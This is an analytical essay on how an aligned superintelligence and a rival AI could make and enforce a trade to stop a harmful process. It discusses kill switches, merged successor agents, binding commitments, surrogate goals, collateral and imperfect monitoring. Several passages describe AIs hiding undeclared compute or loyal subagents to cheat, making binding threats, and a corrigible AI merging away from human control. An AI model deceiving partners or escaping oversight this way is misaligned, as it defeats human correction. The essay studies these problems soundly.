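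A kill switch gives its holder power over an honest partner as well as a dishonest one. An aligned AI with such a switch could demand its 5 units back by threatening to destroy all the rival's new computers. A rival that expected this would refuse to install the switch, unless it worked only on proof of a breach or destroyed something valuable to both sides.

Forethought also suggests that the two countries build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military under the control of AIs that uphold the agreement. Human history gives little reason to expect this to work, because an enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers is also the most valuable thing either could capture. Suppose each of the two superintelligences has resources worth 1,000 units, and whichever captures the enforcer can take the other's resources. For the rival, even a 1 percent chance of capturing it is worth 10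 units, more than it earns from three periods of honest trade.

Forethought thinks capture could matter much less if AIs controlled the enforcer, since both sides would design those AIs and their motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Joint design helps because each side can inspect the system before it has any power, but verification probably wouldn't be easy. Chips and compilers can contain sabotage that is very hard to detect, and Leskelä notes that two agents may have different blind spots. The better engineer might hide a flaw that the other could not find. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture of these methods could sustain a deal between great powers, though the human leaders might find the methods too strange and untested to rely on.

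### A successor that holds both sides' resources

Dai's alternative to trading is a merger. Companies that want to cooperate can trade, which requires them to bargain and enforce contracts. They can also merge, which avoids some of this but leaves owners with managers who pursue their own interests. Dai argues that AIs could merge without this problem by building a third AI with goals they had both agreed on and giving it everything they had. They would have to verify its goals only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

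Tim Freeman had proposed a similar procedure for a single agent that wants to prove what code it runs. The agent agrees to let a new machine replace it. Both parties watch the construction and see the code go in, and the old agent then hands over its resources and shuts down. Dai extended this to two agents with one successor:

1. The aligned AI and the rival exchange proposals until they agree on a program for the successor.
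2. They build a machine to run it, and each watches every stage of the work.
3. Each checks that the finished machine is running the agreed program.
4. Each transfers its resources, including its factories, energy supplies and passwords.
5. Both original agents shut down.

The fourth step seems to be the dangerous one, because whoever transfers first could lose everything if the other doesn't follow. Dai's solution is to write a fallback into the program. If only one agent transfers its resources, the successor uses them exactly as that agent would have. It carries out the deal only if both transfer. The table shows the payoffs, with the aligned AI's first, assuming that a failed merger leaves both agents where they would have been without a deal.

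| | Rival transfers | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI transfers** | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Aligned AI withholds** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the original game, each agent did better by cheating, no matter what the other did. In this version, an agent never does worse by transferring its resources, and it does better if the other agent transfers too.

A drawback of the fallback is that each agent exposes its mind to the other. A successor that can act exactly as the rival would must contain the rival's way of making decisions, and the aligned AI has to inspect the successor before transferring anything. The builders could limit this exposure with encryption or sealed computers, but they would then depend on those safeguards working.

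The table also assumes that each agent transfers everything or nothing. A rival with 1,000 declared sites and one undeclared site could transfer the 1,000, let its successor start the deal, and leave a copy of itself running the forbidden process at the undeclared site. Allies and subagents still loyal to the old rival could also run the process. Watching the successor being built does not reveal what either side has kept back.

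Merging doesn't determine which deal the agents choose either. Like programs that read each other, a merger can support any arrangement that gives each agent at least what it could secure alone. Dai presented merging as a replacement for courts and left bargaining as a separate problem.

### What the merged agent should maximise

Dai first suggested that the successor maximise a weighted average of the two agents' utility functions, the numerical scores of how much each agent values each outcome. This rule fails in the moral trade. If the successor weights both agents equally, it will stop the process, because the aligned AI gains 10 units and the rival loses only 2. But the combined gain is 8 however much the rival receives in return, so the successor has no reason to transfer the agreed 5 units. If it gives one agent even slightly more weight, it will move as many resources as it can to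 that agent. The rival should therefore accept only a successor whose program requires the agreed transfer.

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found a deeper version of this problem. One AI wants to turn at least 60 percent of the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn at least 60 percent into staples. Each values success at 1 and anything less at 0. They can't both succeed, and both would fail if they fought a ruinous war or split the universe equally.

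Suppose a merged AI would have a 90 percent chance of success if it made paperclips and an 89 percent chance if it made staples. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will make paperclips, so the staple AI will refuse to merge. Both AIs might agree to a successor that tosses a fair coin to decide what to make, which would give them chances of 45 and 44.5 percent. But the coin toss has an expected total utility of 0.895, compared with 0.9 for making paperclips. Under standard decision theory, a lottery can't be better than its best prize, so no agent that follows the theory would prefer the coin toss to making paperclips. Two rational AIs will therefore agree to merge only into an agent that is irrational by the theory's standard.

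The coin toss has to happen after both agents have handed over their resources. If it happened before the merger, the loser would no longer want to hand over its share. The successor also has to respect the result, even though it could raise the expected total by ignoring it.

Differences in belief can cause the same trouble. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is otherwise worth 2 units, and the contents are worth 3 units to each AI. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. On its own, each would try its guess, which it expects to yield 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance. It would expect only 1.35 units from either guess, less than the dollar is worth, so it wouldn't try. Both AIs therefore refuse to merge. Dai concludes that standard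 decision theory suits individuals and that AIs acting for groups may need something broader.

A more basic objection is that the agents might have no utility functions to combine. Leskelä notes that merging suits agents whose goals are stated compactly and formally, and that modern AI isn't developing in that direction. Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, raises the same worry about proofs, though someone replying there points out that superintelligences might not be neural networks. The agents could also avoid the difficulty by merging only in part. A joint successor that controlled only the rival's computers would need the terms of the deal, but not a complete account of what either agent values. Forethought suggests something similar for states, which could gradually combine overlapping functions until they depended on each other, much as EU countries did with trade policy and,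 in many cases, currency.

In the 2019 essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai doubts that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works, could merge with a rival that isn't corrigible in the same way. If the corrigible AI insisted that their merged successor answer to the same humans, the rival would be placing its own resources under those humans' control. If the corrigible AI gave up this requirement, the humans would lose control of their AI.

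### How long a binding can last

A device that binds an agent to a permanent deal has to survive hardware faults. Suppose the terms, including the program that interprets them, take up 10¹⁵ bits, and each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day, a plausible rate for ordinary computer memory. A single copy would pick up about 15,000 errors a day.

A few extra copies solve this problem. If the machine keeps three copies and resets each bit to the majority value every day, an error gets through only when two copies of the same bit flip on the same day, which would first happen after about 4,000 years on average. With five copies, the chance of even one error in a trillion years is about 1 percent. With seven, it is less than one in a trillion. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman rely on this kind of error correction when they argue that advanced AI could preserve a detailed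 set of goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

These figures apply only if the copies fail independently, which they don't if one explosion can destroy them all. Spreading them among the stars protects against explosions but slows repairs. If five widely scattered copies could compare their contents only once every thousand years, about 1.6 errors would go uncorrected each time. Each star system would therefore need several copies of its own for daily repairs, and a supply of energy and spare parts to replace worn-out machines.

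A rival that lasts for trillions of years will redesign itself as well as copy itself, and preserving the binding through redesign is harder. Suppose it redesigns itself once a year, and each new version has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the binding by accident. The binding then has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years. A rival with a million independent settlements should expect about one failure a year. A failure would spread if being unbound let that settlement grow faster than the others.

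The agents could store the original terms and have an unmodified judge approve each new version, as in MacAskill's proposal for an AI that upholds a treaty. This is straightforward if an agent's goals are in a file separate from everything it learns. If goals and knowledge are mixed, as they seem to be in neural networks, learning may change the goals even if every bit is copied perfectly. The judge would then have to recognise a change of goals in a mind far more advanced than its own.

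Unlike inspection, a durable binding could keep working in galaxies that have passed beyond the aligned AI's cosmic horizon, because the enforcer would travel with the rival's probes. The aligned AI would need to be sure, before the probes left, that every one of them carried the enforcer.

Permanence also preserves mistakes. If the agents discover a new kind of suffering computation after a thousand years, an unchangeable rule will continue to allow it, but a changeable rule gives the rival something to attack. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad rule but reopen the bargaining.

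### When both sides commit to too much

A device that lets an agent make binding promises also lets it make binding demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before learning that the demands are incompatible.

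In the numerical example, if each agent commits to getting 60 percent of the 8 units that the trade creates, each must gain 4.8. The rival would stop only for at least 2 + 4.8 = 6.8 units, and the aligned AI would pay at most 10 − 4.8 = 5.2. No price satisfies both, so both get 0 for as long as their commitments last. If they were 900 light-years apart, each could make this mistake at any time in the 900 years before it could learn of the other's commitment.

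An agent could commit to demanding 60 percent unless the other made an incompatible demand. But an opponent that knew this could make such a demand and wait for the first agent to back down. Fear of being exploited this way may push both agents towards unconditional demands.

Binding threats are more dangerous than binding prices. Leskelä points out that many ways of proving a commitment require the other side's help, which gives some protection against threats. The aligned AI would willingly inspect a rival that was binding itself to stop the process. But if the rival was binding itself to expand the process unless it was given 5 units, the aligned AI could refuse to inspect it, and the rival would struggle to prove the threat was real. This protection is weakest against simple automatic devices, which are easy to understand from outside and much better suited to destruction than to complicated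 trades.

### Making failed bargains less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. Each makes the same demands as before, but they arrange for failed negotiations to do less damage.

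One method is a surrogate goal. The aligned AI could build a successor that objects to some harmless event, such as a machine printing a meaningless pattern, slightly more than it objects to the threatened suffering. The successor would have to be just as likely to give in to a threat to print the pattern as to an equally credible threat to cause suffering. If printing also took slightly fewer of the rival's resources, the rival would do better to threaten that instead. If the successor refused and the rival carried out its threat, the machine would print the pattern, which the original aligned AI wouldn't mind.

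Alternatively, the agents could agree to simulate a war if negotiations failed, and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. Each would bargain as if the war were going to be real. (In a moral trade, they would have to make sure that the simulated war contained no simulated victims.)

The agents could also agree on a fallback for incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes 2024 work by DiGiovanni and colleagues in which such a fallback leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully given in to the other. In the example above, an agent that gave in would get 3.2 of the 8 units, or 40 percent. Both agents could get this much by trading at a price of 6 in four periods out of five. Neither gains by holding out for the fallback, since it gives them no more than giving in would.

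It is less certain whether each agent would choose to take part. A rival that knows failure will do little harm might demand more, much as someone with insurance might take more risks. The aligned AI would therefore want evidence that the rival would have made the same demands if the aligned AI had refused to take part. The 2024 results assume that agents can verify this counterfactual precisely. They also assume that the agents commit independently, though unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument may hold without this assumption. The agents might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

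The Center expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule the methods out by accident. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. A surrogate goal also arguably works only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, so an aligned AI that committed to its bargaining terms before considering threats might be too late to adopt one that works.

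## Repetition, staged exchange and collateral as deterrents to cheating

An agent that is free to break its promise may still keep it if it would lose more by cheating than it would gain. Cheating may end the trade. If Victoria donates in exchange for Paul giving up meat, she can stop when she finds out that he has gone back to eating it. As Ord points out, occasional checks turn a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one of unknown length, and both sides have reason to keep the deal if they expect enough further rounds.

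The number of rounds needed to deter cheating depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight an agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, an agent values 10 units next period as much as 9 units now.

### Losing future trade

Suppose each agent cooperates until it detects a breach and then never trades with the other again, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. Suppose also that neither agent ever mistakes compliance for cheating.

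An honest rival gets 3 units in every period, which it values at 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). If the aligned AI detects breaches immediately, a rival that cheats gets 5 units once and nothing afterwards. Honesty is at least as good for the rival if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.4. The aligned AI values honest trade at 5/(1 − δ) and would get 10 units by withholding a payment, so its δ has to be at least 0.5 for honesty to be at least as good.

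The aligned AI might not notice a breach immediately. If it notices with probability p in each period, a rival that keeps cheating gets 5 units now and has a 1 − p chance of doing so again in the next period. This is worth 5/(1 − δ(1 − p)), which is no more than the honest rival's 3/(1 − δ) if p ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(3δ).

If detection is instead certain but takes k periods, the rival collects 5 units in each of them, for a discounted total of 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good as cheating if δᵏ ≥ 0.4. The table shows what these two conditions require.

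| Rival's δ | Lowest chance of detection per period | Longest delay before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 1 period |
| 0.9 | 7.4% | 8 periods |
| 0.99 | 0.67% | 91 periods |
| 0.999 | 0.07% | 915 periods |

If the rival is patient, the aligned AI therefore needs very few inspections. Suppose the rival has 1,000 declared sites and runs the forbidden process at one of them. Seven random visits per period give a 0.7 percent chance of finding it, which is enough to deter cheating if δ is 0.99. But patience doesn't help if the process runs somewhere the aligned AI will never look, because p is then zero.

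More general results also suggest that a deal can survive slow detection. The folk theorem says that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of arrangements. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends it to games in which each player sees the others' actions after a fixed delay. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extend it to random delays, including cases where some information never arrives. Their players wait before responding so that late information has time to arrive.

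The rival must be more patient when periods are longer. A rival with a δ of 0.99 per year has a δ of only about 0.37 per century, so it would comply under yearly checks but cheat if the aligned AI could check only once a century. A rival 900 light-years away, which could benefit from a breach for 1,800 years, would need a yearly δ of at least about 0.9995 to comply, which means discounting the future by no more than about 0.05 percent a year.

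Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence would probably be quite patient, because a digital agent can make backups and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. This is some reason to expect a high δ, but an agent with a long future may still care little about it.

Even a patient agent discounts future payments if the trade might end. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that the rival will be destroyed or stop needing the payments, its effective δ can't exceed 0.98. Growth lowers δ further, because a rival that can double its resources every year by reinvesting them will value a unit next year at half a unit today, unless the payments grow too. Deals may therefore be hardest to sustain in the early years, when both agents are expanding fastest.

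### When both sides know the end date

The calculations above assume that there might always be another period. Suppose instead that both agents know the deal will end after 1,000 periods. In the last period, neither has any future trade to lose, so both cheat. Since both will cheat in period 1,000 whatever happens earlier, they have nothing to lose by cheating in period 999 either. The same reasoning applies to period 998, and so on back to the first.

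John Nash was apparently the first to make this argument about finite games (Friedman and Oprea, 2012, *A Continuous Dilemma*). He also noted that patient players could cooperate if the game went on forever, although permanent cheating by both would remain an equilibrium. People don't always follow the argument for finite games. In the first published account of the prisoner's dilemma, from 1952, two people played 100 rounds and cooperated in most of them. Superintelligent agents may be less likely to cooperate in a finite game, because both can see the flaw.

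This is a serious problem for deals about distant galaxies. As the expansion of space carries two agents apart, both can calculate when the last message between them will arrive. Neither can punish what the other does after that, so the deal has a known end and could unravel billions of years early.

An end date can also be deliberate. Forethought suggests that two great powers could negotiate in stages, starting with an agreement about resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and negotiating again near the end of that period. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But whichever side is stronger when the first agreement expires will get better terms in the next one. Both sides might therefore race for a better bargaining position before then, and the first agreement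 might collapse.

The agents could avoid a fixed final year by extending a 20-year deal every year. They could also secure cooperation in the last period by some means other than the prospect of more trade. If both are sure to cooperate in period 1,000, each has something to lose by cheating in period 999, and the argument for cheating, which works backward from cheating in the last period, no longer applies.

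### Putting up collateral

Collateral is something valuable that an agent forfeits if it breaks its promise, so it can deter cheating even in the final period, when there will be no further trade. Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) describes a simple game in which one player can post a "hostage" before the other decides whether to trust that player. If a breach always leads to forfeiture, the hostage has to be worth more than the gain from cheating. For the rival, that gain is 5 − 3 = 2 units.

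Like an enforcer's penalty, a deposit has to be larger if detection is uncertain. If the aligned AI detects the breach with probability p, the deposit must be at least 2/p, or 200 units if p is 1 percent. That is as much as the rival earns from 67 periods of honest trade. More generally, Ord points out that escrow can work even when discovery is unlikely, if the parties put in enough money.

An idle deposit of that size would reduce the rival's gain. With a δ of 0.99, waiting one period for 200 units is like losing 2 units, which is two-thirds of the rival's gain of 3. With a δ of 0.9, the loss would be 20 units per period, and the rival would refuse.

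In a deal with no end date, an idle deposit doesn't add to the deterrent. With a δ of 0.99, honest trade is worth 300 units to the rival. If the deposit reduces its gain from 3 units per round to 1, the trade is worth only 100, so with the 200-unit deposit it still stands to lose only 300. The best collateral is something the rival can go on using, such as a star that it must surrender if the aligned AI catches it cheating. With a star worth 200 units, it could lose 500, because the trade would still be worth 300.

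### Who could hold the deposit?

In Ord's version of escrow, an outsider could hold the money and society could enforce the terms. The aligned AI and the rival have no such outsider, though they could build an automated escrow holder if each could verify how it worked. Otherwise, each has to hold the other's collateral. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applies the old practice of exchanging hostages to business, where companies may have to protect each other against losses from a broken agreement.

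A holder may be tempted to invent a breach and keep the deposit. Suppose the aligned AI holds 200 units of the rival's energy as a deposit. If its own δ is 0.99, its trade from the next period onwards is worth 495 units, so it would lose more than it gained by stealing the deposit. If its δ is 0.9, that trade is worth only 45 units, so it would gain by stealing the deposit.

Williamson's solution is to choose a hostage that is worth much more to its owner than to its holder. A king who loves two daughters equally should send the one the other side would be less eager to keep. Similarly, if the rival valued some harmless arrangement of matter for its own sake, such as paperclips, it could build a large store of them in the aligned AI's territory. The paperclips would satisfy the rival's goals for as long as they existed, so they would be useful to it even while held as collateral, and the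 aligned AI would gain little by destroying them.

An aligned AI that gains nothing by destroying the paperclips might not bother to do so after a breach, and the rival could count on that. The aligned AI could also threaten to destroy them unless the rival made further concessions. A hostage that the holder values avoids the first problem and, as Raub notes, gives the holder some compensation, but it makes theft more tempting.

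Offering collateral can also signal that a rival intends to keep its promises. A rival that plans to cheat has some chance of losing its deposit, so it expects to lose more by posting one than an honest rival would. A more complete model by Raub includes this signalling effect and the possibility that something goes wrong even though nobody has cheated. That possibility makes very large deposits less attractive, even to honest agents.

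### Splitting a deal into small steps

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a way to trade with less collateral. Two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Whoever gives second will be tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to go first. If they alternate small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time, because each can stop as soon as the other does.

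Suppose the rival agrees to dismantle 100 machines permanently for 500 units. The aligned AI could lose all 500 if it pays everything first, but it never risks more than 5 if it pays 5 units for each machine in turn. A rival that takes a payment without dismantling the machine gains 2 units more than it would by dismantling it, but gives up the 3 units it would have earned from each remaining machine.

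Only the last step lacks this protection. If each agent detects a breach immediately, deposits of slightly more than 2 units from the rival and slightly more than 5 from the aligned AI would secure that step. The prospect of reaching it would then deter cheating at the step before, and so on back to the first. A little over 7 units of collateral could therefore support a deal that creates 800 units of value.

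Splitting the deal helps much less if verification is poor. If the aligned AI has a 1 percent chance of noticing that a machine is still running, the loss of future steps deters the rival only while at least 67 machines remain. Once fewer remain, the agents need a large deposit again. The method also assumes that completed steps are not reversed. A rival that can easily rebuild the machines could take all 500 units and then start running machines again.

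Cheating can happen in small steps too. The rival might restart one process out of 100 and wait to see whether the aligned AI will end the whole trade over it. Schelling recommends making the penalties small as well. A government that threatens to cut off all foreign aid may not be believed, because this would hurt both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is more believable, and a few such cuts early on can show that the government is serious.

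Schelling also suggests penalising preparations. Someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog should threaten a modest punishment for each step he takes towards the dog. By the same reasoning, the deal should treat any undeclared computer as a breach, even an empty one. Proving that a computer was undeclared is easier than proving what ran on it, and the aligned AI can respond before anyone suffers.

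### Breaches that win everything

All of these methods assume that the victim of a breach will still be able to respond. In Forethought's proposed deal between the United States and China, the two countries could grow in proportion, with each ready to retaliate if the other grew too fast. For this to work, each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, both must care enough about future cooperation, and no single breach can be decisive. Forethought compares the idea to nuclear arms treaties that used satellites and inspections. It also points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that each side would remain vulnerable.

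Suppose the rival could use a breach to build a weapon in secret and capture resources worth 1,000 units from the aligned AI. If its δ is 0.99, honest trade is worth 300 units to it, so it would do better to attack if its chance of success were above 30 percent, even if failure ended the trade forever. Only a very large deposit would change this, and the rival could take the deposit back if it won.

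Agents that value each extra unit of resources less as they gain more would be less tempted to cheat. In Forethought's example, two powers can each have 5,000 units under a deal, or they can compete, leaving the winner with 10,000 and the loser with 1. An agent that values every unit equally prefers to compete if its chance of winning is above 50 percent. An agent that values every tenfold increase in its resources equally prefers the deal unless its chance of winning is above about 92 percent. But an agent with simple goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, may well value every unit equally.

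Thompson argues that even a superintelligence with no serious opponents might not take everything. If it is patient, it does better to tax weaker agents than to plunder them, because plunder would leave them with less reason to produce. This incentive might save the aligned AI from destruction, but it wouldn't enforce the moral trade, because a dominant rival could collect taxes and keep running the forbidden process.

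Agents that rely on repeated trade therefore have to maintain a balance of power as well as watch for breaches. Forethought worries that the technologies needed to break away may be relatively easy to accumulate in secret. The aligned AI may have to monitor weapons, factories and expansion into new territory, even if all it wants from the trade is an end to suffering.

### Which penalties can an aligned AI use?

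Ending the trade seems like a mild penalty, but it harms others besides the rival. The forbidden process starts running again, the minds inside it suffer, and the aligned AI loses its gain of 5 units per period. After a breach, both agents would be better off resuming the trade, and a rival that foresees this may not believe that the aligned AI will stay away forever.

The aligned AI could instead respond to a breach by continuing to trade on worse terms for the rival, for example by permanently lowering the price it pays from 5 units to 3. With a δ of 0.99, losing 2 units in every later period is equivalent to losing 198 units now, which deters a breach if the chance of detection is slightly above 1 percent. The process stays stopped, and the aligned AI gains 7 units per period instead of 5, so it has no reason to forgive the rival early. But the rival now gains only 1 unit per period from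 honest trade, so deterring another breach requires a detection chance of about 2 percent, even if the rival believes that a second breach would end the trade.

This penalty also gives the aligned AI a motive to make false accusations. But an innocent rival would know the accusation was false and could refuse the lower price, and the aligned AI would then lose the trade.

The aligned AI could also punish cheating by seizing resources. Thompson lists fines, forfeited bonds and limits on electricity or computing power among the ways humans might punish an AI they can still control. Taking the rival's energy could leave it less able to run the forbidden process, and the aligned AI could use that energy to prevent suffering elsewhere. Collateral that the aligned AI already holds is especially useful because seizing it doesn't require a fight.

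Other kinds of retaliation would cause harm. Bombing the rival's data centres might kill the minds the deal was meant to protect, and others uninvolved in the breach. Hurting the rival's subagents would be just as objectionable, and might not deter a rival indifferent to their suffering. Destroying its paperclips would be a more effective penalty and would harm no one.

In Thompson's model, a threat to impose sanctions is believable only if imposing them is less bad for the punisher than tolerating the breach. Suppose an attack would use 4 units of resources and cause harm that the aligned AI values at −30. The attack would be worthwhile if it stopped a breach that would otherwise continue for at least four periods, with a loss of 10 units in each, but not if the breach was already over. A rival that can read the aligned AI's code would know this. If the AI has strict rules against harming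 innocent minds, the rival would also know that the AI would not carry out some threats. Similarly, the rival can rely on the AI's promises if the AI has a strict rule against breaking them.

The aligned AI could leave the attack to an automated enforcer that would carry it out regardless. But if the rival misunderstood the threat, doubted it or cheated anyway, the attack would cause the kind of suffering the AI wants to prevent.

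An aligned AI that refuses to retaliate by causing suffering needs either better detection or more collateral, but this matters little if it can already detect breaches reasonably well. With a δ of 0.99, a rival that expects a breach to end the trade permanently would lose 297 units of future gains, which is enough to deter it if the chance of detection is at least 0.67 percent. If that chance is only 0.1 percent, the total penalty has to be 2,000 units, so the rival would have to put up about 1,700 units of collateral that it could go on using.

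The rival may have no such scruples. It could respond to a lower price or a seized deposit by expanding the forbidden process until the aligned AI reversed the penalty. If the aligned AI refused to give in, as it would with any other threat, it might have to accept more suffering than the original breach caused.

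## Trading when compliance cannot be verified

Sometimes no inspection, proof, binding device or deposit will give the aligned AI good evidence that its rival has stopped the process it promised to stop. The process may run on undeclared hardware, or in a region that is now beyond the cosmic horizon. The aligned AI can still offer a deal, but it has to decide how much an unverified promise is worth.

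### Pricing a doubtful promise

Suppose the aligned AI believes that the rival will keep its promise to stop with probability q. If the rival were certain to stop, the promise would be worth 10 units to the aligned AI. With the doubt, it is worth 10q, and the aligned AI should give no more than that in return. An honest rival loses 2 units by stopping, so it needs at least 2 in return. If q is 0.6, any amount between 2 and 6 units is acceptable to both, but if q is below 0.2, no amount is. The aligned AI should give the usual 5 units only if q is at least 0.5.

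The rival may also doubt the aligned AI. If it thinks there is a probability r that the aligned AI will keep its promise, it will stop only for a promise of at least 2/r units. An aligned AI that intends to keep its promise will offer at most 10q units. Both can be satisfied only if q times r is at least 0.2. If each is 50 percent confident in the other, the product is 0.25, and a promise of 4 to 5 units works. If each is 40 percent confident, the product is 0.16 and the trade fails, even though it would have created 8 units of value.

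Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay on deals between humans and misaligned AIs, suggests making up for doubt with a more generous offer, but warns that an implausibly high offer may be hard to believe. If the aligned AI promised 50 units for a stop it values at 10, the rival would have good reason to think it didn't intend to keep its promise.

### How cheats drive out honest sellers

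These calculations treat q as fixed, but q depends on which rivals would accept the offer. A rival that plans to cheat loses nothing by agreeing, so it accepts any offer worth more than zero, while an honest rival accepts only if the offer covers what it loses by complying.

The economist George Akerlof explained the consequences in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $2,000 to a buyer, and the other half are "lemons" worth $1,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $1,500. If the owners of good cars won't sell for less than $1,600, they keep their cars, and only lemons are left on the market. Economists call this adverse selection.

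The same thing can happen to the aligned AI if it doesn't know how much the rival loses by stopping. Suppose it thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the rival will cheat, a 45 percent chance that the rival is honest and loses 7 units by stopping, and a 10 percent chance that the rival is honest and loses 2.

| Price | Rivals that accept | Chance that a rival that accepts is honest | Value of the promise |
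|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | All of them | 55% | 5.5 |
| From 2 to just under 7 | Cheats, and honest rivals that lose 2 | 18% | 1.8 |
| Below 2 | Only cheats | 0% | 0 |

In every row, the aligned AI would have to give more for the promise than the promise is worth, so it makes no offer. Yet the rival is more likely to be honest than not, and any honest rival would lose less by stopping than the aligned AI would gain.

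An honest agent can't outcompete a cheat by asking for less in return, because the cheat can always ask for even less. The honest agent has to offer something that a cheat would avoid, such as a large deposit or a thorough inspection. But neither would deter a cheat that could never be caught.

### Evidence that is sometimes wrong

Much of the evidence the aligned AI can collect will be only partly reliable. Suppose it has a sensor whose alarm permanently ends the trade. The alarm sounds in 2 percent of the periods in which the rival keeps its word, and more often when the rival cheats.

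With a δ of 0.99, honest trade would be worth 300 units to the rival if there were no false alarms. With false alarms, the rival gets 3 units now and has a 98 percent chance of still having the trade next period, so the trade's value to it, V, is 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 × V. Solving for V gives 3/0.0298, or about 101 units. If the aligned AI has the same δ, its gain shrinks in the same proportion, from 500 units to about 168.

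False alarms also make cheating harder to deter. A rival that cheats for one period gains 2 units and risks losing future trade worth about 100. An honest rival already runs a 2 percent risk of losing that trade, so only the extra risk deters cheating. To be deterred, cheating must therefore raise the chance of an alarm by about 2 percentage points, to 4 percent. Without false alarms, a 0.67 percent chance would be enough.

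Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a similar problem in cartels. The members agree to sell less to keep the price up, but each sees only the market price, not how much the others sell. A drop in price could mean that a member cheated or that demand fell. In the model, a large enough drop sets off a price war, after which the firms go back to cooperating. The threat of a price war deters every firm from cheating, so price wars happen only when demand falls. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they must start the price war anyway, because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

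The aligned AI would be in the same position. If its threat works, the rival never cheats and every alarm is false. But if the aligned AI therefore ignores alarms, the rival can safely cheat.

A temporary penalty does less damage. Suppose the sensor sounds in 20 percent of the periods in which the rival cheats, and still in 2 percent of the others. Suspending the trade for five periods after each alarm is then enough to deter cheating, and honest trade is worth about 274 units to the rival instead of 101. But the forbidden process runs during every suspension, so with one false alarm for every 50 periods of trade, it would run about an eleventh of the time even if the rival never cheated.

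### How much false alarms waste

The most important factor is how much more often the alarm sounds when a rival cheats than when it is honest. Let a be the alarm rate under cheating, f the false alarm rate, and X the rival's loss from each alarm. Deterrence requires (a − f)X to be at least 2. An honest rival loses fX per period on average, so its average loss must be at least 2f/(a − f), which equals 2/(a/f − 1).

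If the alarm sounds twice as often when a rival cheats as when it is honest, false alarms reduce the 3 units that an honest rival earns per period by 2. The loss falls to 0.22 units if the alarm sounds ten times as often, and to 0.02 if it sounds a hundred times as often. If the ratio is below about 1.67, the loss exceeds 3 units, and no penalty of this kind can sustain the trade, however patient the rival is.

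It is therefore better to punish harshly on strong evidence than mildly on weak evidence. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce making this point about cartels. He argues that if a wider range of prices triggers a milder punishment, the trigger is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. Suppose the aligned AI makes its alarm much less sensitive, so that it sounds in 1 percent of periods with cheating and 0.01 percent of periods without it. Ending the trade permanently after an alarm would still deter cheating, and honest trade would be worth 297 units to the rival.

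Fines can avoid even this waste, because the aligned AI receives what the rival loses. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, even if they see only an unreliable public signal of what the others did. Their central condition is that cheating by one player must not produce the same pattern of signals as cheating by another. A drop in the market price doesn't show which member of a cartel cheated, so all of them suffer the price war. In the moral trade, a missing payment points to the aligned AI and an alarm points to the rival.

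With alarm rates of 20 and 2 percent, a fine of about 11.1 units per alarm is enough to deter the rival, and the trade would never have to stop. An honest rival would pay 0.22 units per period on average, which the aligned AI could offset by raising the price from 5 to 5.22.

Both sides must be able to observe the alarm, though, or the aligned AI could report a false one to collect the fine. A fine also can't deter cheating done on a computer hidden so well that it never affects the alarm.

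### Buying something easier to check

The aligned AI could buy something it can see, such as the rival's territory or hardware, instead of relying on evidence this weak. In an earlier example, the rival would lose 12 units by leaving a star alone, and the aligned AI valued that at only 10, so they could not agree on a ban. A sale might still work, because the aligned AI could use the star itself. If it can get 6 units of value from the star's energy, the star is worth 16 to it, and any price between 12 and 16 suits both sides. The aligned AI then decides what runs there and only has to keep intruders out. It could also buy the rival's computers and melt them down.

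The rival can spend the payment on running the same process somewhere else. A conservation group has the same problem if it pays a logging company to spare one forest and the company cuts down another. A purchase reduces suffering only if the rival can't easily replace what it sold, or if it is paid in a form it can't use to run the process.

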